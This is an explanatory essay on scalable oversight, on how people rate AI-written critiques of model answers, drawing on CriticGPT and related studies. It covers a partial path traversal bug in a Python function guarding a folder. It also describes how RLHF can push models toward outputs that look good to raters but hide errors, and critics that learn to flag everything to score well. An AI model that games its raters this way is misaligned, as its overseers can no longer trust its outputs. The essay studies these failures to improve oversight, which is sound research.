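# Rating Critiques: Who Judges the Judgment?

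## What it means to rate a critique, and how the regress arises

A critique is a written claim that a given answer has one or more specific flaws. For example, a programmer might note that a colleague's code crashes on empty input, or a language model might point out a wrong date in a summary. AI developers train models to write critiques because people increasingly have to judge answers they cannot fully check, and a critique shows them where to look. But critiques can be wrong. Rating a critique means deciding whether the alleged flaw exists, in which case the critique is valid, and how much the flaw matters. The rater can also make mistakes, so the rating may need checking too.

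The critic is the person or model that writes the critique, and the judge is the person or model whose verdict counts. The judge usually knows less about the task than the critic, or has less time for it, since otherwise there would be little point in having a critic.

### Training from human feedback

The demand for critiques comes from the way developers train chat assistants. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then turn it into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to the same question, people rate or rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Over many rounds, developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. People only have to recognise a better answer, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics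 Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe as typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one.

A program can rate some tasks, such as by checking who won a game of Go or whether a sum is right. No such program exists for a business strategy, so the training signal comes from people. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, point out that people can lack the time to judge a very long text or the expertise to judge an advanced proof.

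If raters make random mistakes, collecting more ratings will average them out. But if they all miss the same kind of error, the reward model learns to score answers containing that error as good, and training pushes the assistant towards giving such answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the result as outputs that look good to people but contain errors they systematically fail to notice.

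Researchers call the problem of supervising models on such tasks scalable oversight. Most proposals let AI systems help the human judge. Recursive reward modeling trains helpers level by level, and debate has two models argue opposite sides. A critique is about the simplest kind of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed people eight model-written critiques alongside a deliberately misleading summary. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. That is a real gain on a ten-minute task that people already understand well, but they still missed the flaw more than half the time.

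### A function that guards a folder

One small case is enough to show what rating a critique involves. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 programmers, most of them students, a handful of security-related tasks. One task was to write a Python function that opens whatever file the user names, unless the file lies outside a folder called "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later put the same task to ChatGPT and passed the solution to CriticGPT, a model they had trained to write critiques of code. With shortened names, and only the lines that matter, the solution comes to this:

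```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full, "r")
```

The first line turns the user's input into a full path from the root of the disk. The second checks whether that path starts with "/safedir", and the function rejects the input if it doesn't.

According to CriticGPT, the check is insecure because a user could get around it with a symbolic link (a file system entry that redirects to another location) or a directory whose name resembles the safe one. For example, if the disk also holds a folder called "/safedir_backup", the path "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt" starts with "/safedir", so the function opens a file it should refuse. This common mistake is called partial path traversal. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page in the manual for its code scanner CodeQL, describes it in Java and gives it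 a security severity of 9.3.

People do let such code through. The AI assistant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues often proposed a check on how the path starts, and one participant asked for the restriction, got a function of this sort and submitted it. Only 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution to the task, against 29% of those without. The groups were small (33 and 14 people), and after the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the difference on this task could easily be due to chance. The survey answers are more informative, because participants who had the assistant and submitted insecure solutions reported an average trust in it of 4.0 on this task, against 1.5 for those with secure solutions. RLHF provides no way to identify raters who, like them, trust an assistant whose code is insecure.

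Now suppose the judge does not write Python and finds the critique plausible. Then someone, perhaps the model that wrote the function, objects: "The critique doesn't account for `abspath`, which cleans up the path before the check so that nobody can use `..` to get out of the folder. The check uses the file's real location, and if that starts with /safedir, the file is in /safedir."

This objection sounds better informed than the critique, and part of it is true. The Python documentation's *os.path* page confirms that `abspath` collapses "..", the notation for "one folder up". But the critic could answer: "The path /safedir_backup/passwords.txt has no `..` in it, so `abspath` leaves it unchanged and it passes the check. The check only compares characters and doesn't account for folders." This reply is correct, so the objection is wrong and the critique is valid.

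The objection is a critique of a critique. Such an objection can be that the original critique is irrelevant, overstated or incomplete, not only that it is wrong. CriticGPT complained that the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the severity of the other issues it raised in this code. It also recommended comparing the two absolute paths with `commonpath`, or using something more robust. `commonpath` handles the similar name but not symbolic links, because `abspath` leaves them in place (Python's `realpath` resolves them). A link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still pass. What rating does a critique deserve if it is right about a serious flaw, exaggerates some others, and offers a remedy for only half of what it complains about?

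### What a rating is for

That depends on how the rating is used. One use is to train the critic. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate several critiques of each answer, trained a reward model to predict their overall rankings, and then trained the critic to score well with that reward model. This is RLHF applied to critiques instead of answers, and it has the same weakness. If raters favour critiques that sound alarming, the critic learns to write them.

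People also use ratings to measure critics, for example to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. A single grade leaves out too much for this purpose. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique with one serious true finding and one false claim is better than a critique with two correct but minor quibbles. They had contractors score separately, from 1 to 7, whether a critique left out any severe problem, whether it contained an invented problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and how good it was overall. Random rating mistakes have limited effect here because a critic's score is an average over many critiques.

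When the rating is used to reach a verdict on the answer, averages don't help. Saunders and colleagues use a simple rule in one of their measurements: an answer counts as poor if a person finds a critique of it both valid and severe. Under that rule, every mistake about a critique can become a mistake about the answer. A judge can throw out good code by upholding a false critique, or let "/safedir_backup" through by dismissing a valid one. One valid and severe critique is enough to condemn an answer, but rejecting a critique clears the answer only of that alleged flaw.

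### The regress

The judge wanted to know whether the function was safe but could not tell directly. The verdict on the function therefore depended on a verdict on the critique, which depended on a verdict on the objection, which depended on a verdict on the critic's reply. This is the regress of evaluation, in which each judgment needs a further judgment to show that it is correct. A judgment may be correct without a further one, so the regress concerns only how anyone could tell that it is correct.

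It helps to write the chain down. Let $x_0$ be the answer, $x_1$ the critique, and in general let $x_{n+1}$ be the only objection anyone has raised against $x_n$. Suppose the judge cannot assess any of them alone, and suppose that each objection, if right, defeats its target. Then

$$x_n \text{ stands} \iff x_{n+1} \text{ fails}.$$

In the example, $x_3$ stands, so $x_2$ fails, so $x_1$ stands, so $x_0$ fails, which means the function is unsafe. A judge who gets $x_3$ wrong gets all the others wrong too, including the verdict on the function. An error at the far end would affect the verdict just as much in a longer chain. Real disputes have several objections at each level, and many only weaken their target, but each judgment still depends on the ones after it in the same way.

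The chain can stop at a check that needs no further judge. Here, anyone can make a folder called "/safedir_backup", put a file in it, run the function and see whether the file opens. The test settles only whether the flaw exists, and people could still argue about how much it matters.

The chain can also stop at a judge whom everyone trusts without proof. A security engineer calls the function unsafe, and nobody checks that judgment. Most human feedback works like this in practice. Developers add a contractor's rating to the training data because they trust the contractor well enough, perhaps after spot checks by a more senior contractor.

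The remaining way to stop the regress is to rely on agreement among judges. Perry and colleagues did this: two researchers independently graded the security of each solution, and where they disagreed, three of the researchers met and decided by majority. On the "/safedir" task, the two graders scored 0.875 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But judges can also agree because they miss the same problem. The grading criteria for this task named ".." and symbolic links, but not similarly named directories. Two graders who looked only for the named problems could agree that a function was secure because it handled both, even if it still opened files in "/safedir_backup".

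This problem resembles what philosophers call the regress of justification, in which every reason for a belief seems to need a reason of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* distinguishes three positions. Foundationalists accept a finite chain of reasons that does not repeat, coherentists accept a chain that loops back on itself, and infinitists accept one that never ends. When critiques are rated, a test or a trusted judge is a foundation, while agreement is closer to coherence, and no training run can include an infinite chain. Professional evaluators met a practical version of the problem long ago. In *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, Scriven recalls inventing the term "meta-evaluation" when the Urban Institute needed help with evaluations of housing programmes that it had commissioned and could not compare.

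### Two assumptions that often merge

RLHF depends on the assumption that checking is easier than producing. Someone who could not have written the file function may still recognise a good one, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. Saunders and colleagues give this as a reason to expect that a model can find mistakes in its own work, since recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

Whether critiques help depends on a different assumption, that checking a critique is easier than checking the answer. Saunders and colleagues call a general version of this a key assumption, and illustrate it by saying that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Their example doesn't quite fit, because it compares checking a critique with producing one. That is the earlier assumption, that checking is easier than producing, applied to critiques. Wen and colleagues apply it explicitly.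 They argue that someone has to produce a critique too, so if checking is easier than producing, critiquing a critique should be easier than critiquing. Their example is a long mathematical proof, where a reviewer's critique has already picked out the steps that matter.

The claim about checking critiques follows fairly well from the claim about checking in general when the answer is flawed and the critique is valid. The critic has already found the flaw, so the judge has to trace only one path through the function instead of thinking up every kind of path an attacker might try.

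When the critique is false, the inference is much weaker, because the judge has to establish that an apparent problem isn't a real one. That can take as much understanding as judging the answer would have. Even in the easy case of the file function, recognizing that the objection was false took some knowledge of what `abspath` does, which was the sort of knowledge the judge lacked to begin with.

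Some experiments also do not test the assumption that critiques are easier to evaluate than answers. Saunders and colleagues ran some of theirs on artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, which they chose partly because the assumption holds for them. Success on those tasks cannot show that it also holds for code or policy advice. Wen and colleagues conjecture that it holds quite widely, and that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one before. If they are right, a judge who cannot evaluate either the answer or the critique could go up a level or two and find a question they can decide. Where the conjecture fails, going up a level gives the judge a question that is at least as hard.

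## Why judging a critique can be as hard as judging the answer

Rating a critique can involve four questions, and some of them require the judge to know far more than others:

1. Does the alleged flaw exist?
2. Does it matter?
3. Did the critic miss anything worse?
4. If the critic reports no flaw, is that right?

A judge can find out whether the function that guards "/safedir" has the flaw by trying one path of the kind the critic named, without understanding the rest of the code. But whether the flaw matters depends on facts outside the code. It does little harm if the disk has no folder with a similar name and no outsider can create one, but it is serious if the function serves files to strangers and "/safedir_backup" holds passwords.

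Now suppose the critic had made only the true but trivial complaint that the function opens files for reading and not for writing. To see that the critic missed something worse, the judge has to find the problem with similar folder names without any hint from the complaint. That means reviewing the whole function, which is work a critic ought to save the judge.

A report of "no flaw found" can be even harder to check, because a flawed function looks finished to anyone who hasn't thought of the attack that breaks it. Suppose a programmer switches to `commonpath` and the critic finds nothing wrong, although symbolic links still get through. Even if the programmer then adds `realpath` to deal with those links, someone who can write to the folder might swap a file for a link between the check and the call to `open`.

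The difference is one of logical form. Let $V(f)$ mean that $f$ is a real flaw in the answer:

$$\text{there is a flaw: } \exists f\, V(f) \qquad\qquad \text{there is no flaw: } \forall f\, \neg V(f)$$

One example is enough to prove that an answer has a flaw, but the claim that it has none covers every possible flaw, including kinds the judge has never heard of. "The critic missed nothing worse than $f$" also covers every possible flaw, because it means that no real flaw is more severe than $f$.

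Even confirming that a flaw exists can require checking more than one passage. In a sample that Saunders and colleagues published, a summary claims that the woman in a story is holding on to anger, and the critic objects that nothing in the story suggests this. To confirm the objection, the judge has to read the whole story, just as they would to judge the summary.

### What critics and judges miss

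In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three data scientists rate critiques that language models wrote about AI agents' work on multi-step tasks. Each critique concerned a single step, but the annotators saw the whole run, including later steps that the critic had not seen. In one example, the critic had flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error. For the best critic, the annotators agreed with the location of about 88% of the flagged errors but with the explanation of only about 65%, so it often identified a faulty step but misexplained the fault.

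The annotators skipped every run in which no critic had flagged anything, because rating those runs would have meant doing the original evaluation themselves. The dataset therefore shows how often a flagged error is real, but not how many errors the critics missed.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. One human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another had raised about the same paper, and the three models together raised fewer than half of the human reviewers' points. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, yet the scientists rated 82% of those correct. If expert lists overlap this little, judges can't find out what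 a critic missed by comparing the critique with their own list.

Verdicts of "no flaw" are unreliable too. McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Models tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims with known flaws, and one of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews by hand. Every review raised a concern, but it was the actual flaw in 44 of them and something else in the other 56. If a critic always objects, a judge can't learn anything about the answer from the fact that it objected, and has to assess the objection itself.

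### What Saunders and colleagues found

Saunders and colleagues were early to treat rating critiques as a separate task. In 2022, before ChatGPT, they trained one language model to answer questions, judge whether an answer contains any flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique is valid and helpful. Because one model did all four tasks, the critic had access to whatever the answerer had learned.

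The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. For example, a model asked about the setting of one story described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. For summaries the model had written, labelers working alone found something to criticise in 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found something to criticise in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9.

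That drop may have occurred because unassisted labelers passed many flawed summaries, or because assisted labelers accepted bad critiques. To find out, the researchers asked the people who had written the deliberately misleading summaries in the same experiment to judge the labelers' critiques of them. They considered 71% of the critiques valid when the labelers had had help and 73% when they had not. So help did not make labelers noticeably more likely to accept bad critiques, at least on the misleading summaries. But with or without help, the people who had written the summaries judged more than a quarter of the reported flaws to be invalid.

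### What agreement shows about difficulty

Saunders and colleagues also had labelers rank critiques of the same answer by helpfulness. Two labelers agreed on which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, we would expect labelers to agree about them more often, so this result is weak evidence that they are not much easier to judge.

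One reason is that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose each labeler independently picks the better critique with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.85.$$

On that assumption, 75% agreement means the labelers judge quite well. But if the labelers share a blind spot, they can agree and both be wrong. And if two critiques are about equally good, labelers will disagree without either being wrong. Critiques of the same short summary are often near-duplicates. In one published sample, human labelers marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful and "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful.

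A ranking by helpfulness also mixes up whether a flaw exists with whether it matters. Kim and colleagues asked about these separately, and a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 60% of the time on whether it was significant, for which they had three options. These percentages are not clear evidence that significance is harder to judge, because the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the statistic. The scientists rated most criticisms correct, so two people who gave that rating equally often but at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less distorted by such lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

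The best evidence that critiques are easier to judge comes from philosophy, where people rarely agree on the answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue that it is easier to evaluate an argument about utilitarianism, for example, than to decide whether utilitarianism is true. To test this, they had four raters score the same 52 critiques and two more score some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a 0-to-1 scale. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

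Such agreement takes a lot of work, though, and the raters still had to decide how much of the wider debate to consider. One text in the dataset argues that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique rests on the principle that an act can only be wrong if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find this principle intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong on its own, but it looks weaker to someone who knows the standard objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to find a middle ground between ignoring such objections and counting them fully, and did not always agree on where it was.

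### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A judge who relies on critiques sees only the flaws that the critic can put into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how many flaws this leaves out. They compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating good answers from bad ones (D) and critiquing them (C). To put all three on one scale, they measured the quality of the answer that each ability yields:

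- For G, take a single answer from the model.
- For D, sample $N$ answers and keep the one that the model itself considers least likely to contain a flaw.
- For C, sample $N$ answers, have the model write a critique of each, and have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. Keep the answer that comes off best.

This procedure is called best-of-$N$ sampling, and the main results use $N = 2$. The gap between critique and discrimination is $D - C$. A positive gap suggests that the model can detect flaws it doesn't manage to explain.

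One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a random one of the $N$ answers. A single answer scores 0.5. Even a perfect chooser scores only $1 - \frac{1}{2N}$, because the random answer is sometimes the one it chose, which counts as half a win. With two answers the maximum is 0.75, so differences between the three abilities have to fit between 0.5 and 0.75.

People judged the summaries and their critiques. For the other tasks, a program had the right answer and could check whether a critique was valid.

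| Task | What the critique has to name | $D - C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | any flaw | positive |
| 3-SAT (finding true/false values that meet a list of conditions) | a condition that the answer violates | positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | a wrong digit and its correct value | negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | negative |
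| RACE (reading comprehension) | a question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | negative |

For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. For 3-SAT, the gap was positive even though anyone can check a critique by looking at one short condition, which the critic still has to find.

The negative gaps, which seem to mean that the model explained more flaws than it detected, probably come from the check inside C. When the model criticises a sum, it can guess which digit is wrong, and the checker rejects bad guesses. The model gets no such help when it discriminates. Saunders and colleagues suggest replacing the checker with the model's own rating of its critique. They suspect that discrimination would then score higher than critiquing on these three tasks too, but they did not test this.

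So a negative gap shows what a critic can do with a reliable checker, but not whether it could do without one. The measure also assumes that the judge recognises a valid critique, which is the point in dispute. On the artificial tasks, the program guarantees this. On the summaries, human labelers judged both the critiques and the answers, so a type of flaw that they all overlook would not appear in the results.

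One possible explanation for the positive gap for summaries is that the model recognised the writing style of a labeler whose answers often contain flaws. It could then rate an answer as poor without having detected a particular flaw to describe in a critique. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Discrimination also outperformed critiques in a small test of two-step debate, in which a model's rating of the critique decides the verdict on the answer.

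### The objections and the reply

Saunders and colleagues list several objections to their own approach. One is that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad answer. Cooper and colleagues have a neat example of how alike a bad critique and a good one can look. It concerns an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
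2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". According to another, it fails because the second premise implicitly makes a moral claim, since if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true too. Both critics reject the argument for containing a hidden moral claim, but the first critique is wrong because the first premise only reports what someone believes. Three human raters gave the first critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised it for spotting the hidden "ought". A judge can tell which critique is right only by working out where the argument goes wrong, and a judge who can do that hardly needs the critique.

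Another objection is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people can tell that a photo shows a cat, but would struggle to explain why it isn't a dog. If a model distrusts an answer for reasons it can't explain, it can't write a critique for the judge to rate.

The last objection is that some questions only lead to harder ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. To judge an answer, people may need help with complex economic questions, and to judge that help, they may need predictions about the effects of climate change. The help is then no easier to evaluate than the original answer, and evaluating it leads back to the subject of climate change.

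But they also argue that it is easier to check an alleged bug than to find one. They imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human raters would pass code that contains it, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn to do the same. But people might recognise the vulnerability if someone pointed it out. A critic that learned what people can confirm could therefore reveal a flaw that no rater would have found.

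This is a strong argument, and the "/safedir" function supports it, since a judge who has never thought about similar folder names can confirm the problem in a minute. But it applies only to flaws that the critic names and the judge can test. McAleese and colleagues warn that their contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims, or to spot important problems that a critique leaves out. The argument doesn't cover those omissions, because the judge has no alleged bug to check.

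### How people check what they can't settle

When judges can't settle a question, they fall back on what they already believe about the source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers and 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

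GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions ended up answering 73% correctly and those without 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

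This is the inference from "no flaw found" to "no flaw", and it isn't always foolish. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 30% of wrong answers and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81.$$

So a small rise in confidence is reasonable when the search finds nothing, even if the answer is wrong. But the search would expose the error in 30% of the cases where the answer is wrong, and confidence should then fall sharply. A well-calibrated searcher's average confidence in wrong answers, measured in log odds as in the study, should therefore fall. The participants' average rose, so they gave too much weight to finding nothing. Their confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some value.

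The research questions didn't help much, perhaps because experts thought only 39% of them were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on lay people, and that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or easier checks.

They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Harder questions may have taken more messages, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. As models improve, people using that strategy score higher without doing any real checking.

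Reading arguments for both answers may help judges a little. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone scored 75%, people who talked to it scored 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, adds that reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. An argument for the other answer serves partly as a critique, so this modestly supports showing judges critiques even if they can't fully assess them.

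The form of the help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. On these, people working alone were right about 69% of the time, and those who saw the search results and quotations it had collected were right 73% of the time.

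Other people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. They did much better than unaided people when the verdict was right (86% against 71%) but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people on the sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and no worse on the others. This is a problem for critiques, because every critique includes a verdict that the answer is flawed.

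When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Adding the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate than they were on their own.

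## Rating critiques against flaws known in advance

The most direct way to stop the regress is to establish what is wrong with an answer before anyone critiques it. If a programmer plants a bug in a function and writes down what the bug does, a rater can compare a critique with that note instead of reviewing the function. A flaw planted or recorded beforehand is a reference flaw. The rater can also use the note to tell that a critic missed something when the critic reports no flaw or only a trivial one.

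### Planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs. Their contractors, who came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, worked through these steps:

1. Edit code that ChatGPT wrote so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if you had caught it in a colleague's code.
3. Run a critic on the edited code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once.
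4. Rate four critiques of the edited code: three by models, and one made from your own description.

The researchers didn't strictly enforce the requirement that the critic miss the bug, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. The researchers also updated the critic twice, so contractors had to keep coming up with bugs that a better critic would miss.

Raters scored each critique for inclusion, meaning whether it points out the described bug, as well as for omissions, invented problems, nitpicks and overall quality. They could judge inclusion by comparing two short texts, the critique and the bug description, but they had to understand the code to give the other scores.

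Raters agreed significantly more often about inclusion than about the other scores. When they compared two critiques overall, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary low-rated answer, but agreed much more if it had a planted bug and a description. Some of this higher agreement may be because planted bugs were more severe on average, so a critique that missed one was more obviously worse.

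McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code. These critics did far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 in place of human raters. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. Unmodified code also contains fewer severe bugs to learn from, which could explain part of the difference.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than unaided contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But catching more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts on answers. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a programming-contest problem. A test suite had already established which solution was correct. Critiques from an early version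 of the critic did not help the contractors significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get correct ones, and they suspect a critic couldn't match that effort in a single attempt.

### The claims a reference can't score

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to mention the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A critic trained only to mention the planted bug would therefore learn to flag everything.

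To control this, they generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for length. A larger $\lambda$ gives critiques that cover more of the real problems and make more false claims. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better combination of the two than any setting of $\lambda$ did, partly by deleting some of its comments.

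A small example shows why the reference can't separate the true claims from the false ones. Suppose a contractor starts from a version of the "/safedir" function that uses both `realpath` and `commonpath`, and swaps the `commonpath` test for the faulty one:

```python
full = os.path.realpath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full, "r")
```

The contractor notes that the check lets through folders with similar names, such as "/safedir_backup". A critic then makes three claims:

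1. A path in "/safedir_backup" passes the check.
2. A link inside "/safedir" that leads to "/etc" passes the check.
3. Someone could swap the file for a link after the check but before the call to `open`.

The claim about "/safedir_backup" matches the note. The claim about "/etc" is false, because `realpath` follows the link before the check. The claim about swapping the file is true, and the problem predates the contractor's changes. But a rater who has only the note sees two complaints about links, neither of which is in the note. To tell which one is true, the rater has to know what `realpath` does and when it runs.

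Suppose a critic makes three claims, two of them correct, and the reference contains only one of the correct ones. The critic should score two out of three. It scores one out of three if the rater counts everything outside the reference as false, and one out of one if the rater ignores those claims.

Researchers have used both rules. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, and counted a correct report of any other defect as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, measures only how many of the known flaws a reviewer finds, because comments outside the reference may be valid. That is fairer to a reviewer who finds something new, but a reviewer who complains about every line can score as well as a careful one.

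The choice of rule matters because even expert lists leave out a lot. For *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts listed the issues in 50 proposed code changes. Each new pass over the same 50 found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign of levelling off. The list now has 136 issues. At least three review tools have flagged each of 41 other concerns, though some of these may be false alarms that the tools share. Two of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools, and the paper argues for measuring whether programmers act on a comment instead. Still, expert lists are likely to be incomplete, because human reviewers of the same scientific paper raise few of the same points.

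Answers known to be correct can help test whether a critic reports false flaws, since any serious flaw it reports in one of them must be false. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs, each with one correct and one buggy version, and asked for a verdict on one version at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs that a model rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1, which rejected 59%, missed only 2% of the bugs, so it would have looked excellent on a test with only buggy designs.

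### Planted bugs and natural ones

A critic's score on planted bugs is useful only if it indicates how well the critic finds bugs that occur in practice. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. Part of the difference is due to selection, because the comparison included only natural bugs that someone had already found. The effect on training is more worrying, because CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

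Bugs that a program plants tend to be too easy to find. Mahmud had 42 designs with both planted bugs and real ones, which other models had made while writing code. On these designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs planted by changing a single operator. A swapped operator is one visibly odd symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is in code that it wrote to look right.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger difference for ordinary software. F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's claims that are right with the share of known bugs it finds, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. F1 also falls when a reviewer raises valid points that are not among the known bugs, so the drop may overstate how much harder real bugs are to find.

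### Experts who record natural errors

Experts can avoid artificial bugs by recording mistakes that models make on their own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets, some with natural errors and some with planted ones. For the medical dataset, the researchers chose exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and had two clinicians write detailed assessments of its reasoning, which took a median of 29 minutes per question.

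A later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, the newest from 2025. Each model had to decide whether a solution was correct and name any error. Another model then compared that error with the expert's description. The table gives the best result for each dataset. CELS, which covers law, Lojban and surgery, has a row for each subject.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Usable size | Verdict (F1) | Named the expert's error |
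|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes | 222 solutions | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | planted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts | 382 solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mainly mathematics) | planted by GPT-4, reviewed by the researchers | 190 solutions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 (arguments about code) | faulty arguments by GPT-4 | 1,266 arguments | 0.97 | 77% |
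| CELS Law | mistakes in model-written arguments | 522 sentences | 0.90 | 82% |
| CELS Lojban | mistakes in model-written arguments | 1,218 sentences | 0.90 | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | mistakes in model-written arguments | 2,282 sentences | 0.94 | 82% |

The two result columns are on different scales, so the gap between verdicts and explanations is easier to see within a single model's results. In the 2025 version, two OpenAI models often recognised that a science solution was flawed but blamed something other than the recorded first error. o3-mini recognised 96% of the flawed solutions but named that error in only 62%, and GPT-4o recognised 75% but named it in 41%.

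Some of those mismatches come from the reference itself, because people can reasonably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Even when o3, a stronger model, saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, it picked the same first error as the experts only 79% of the time.

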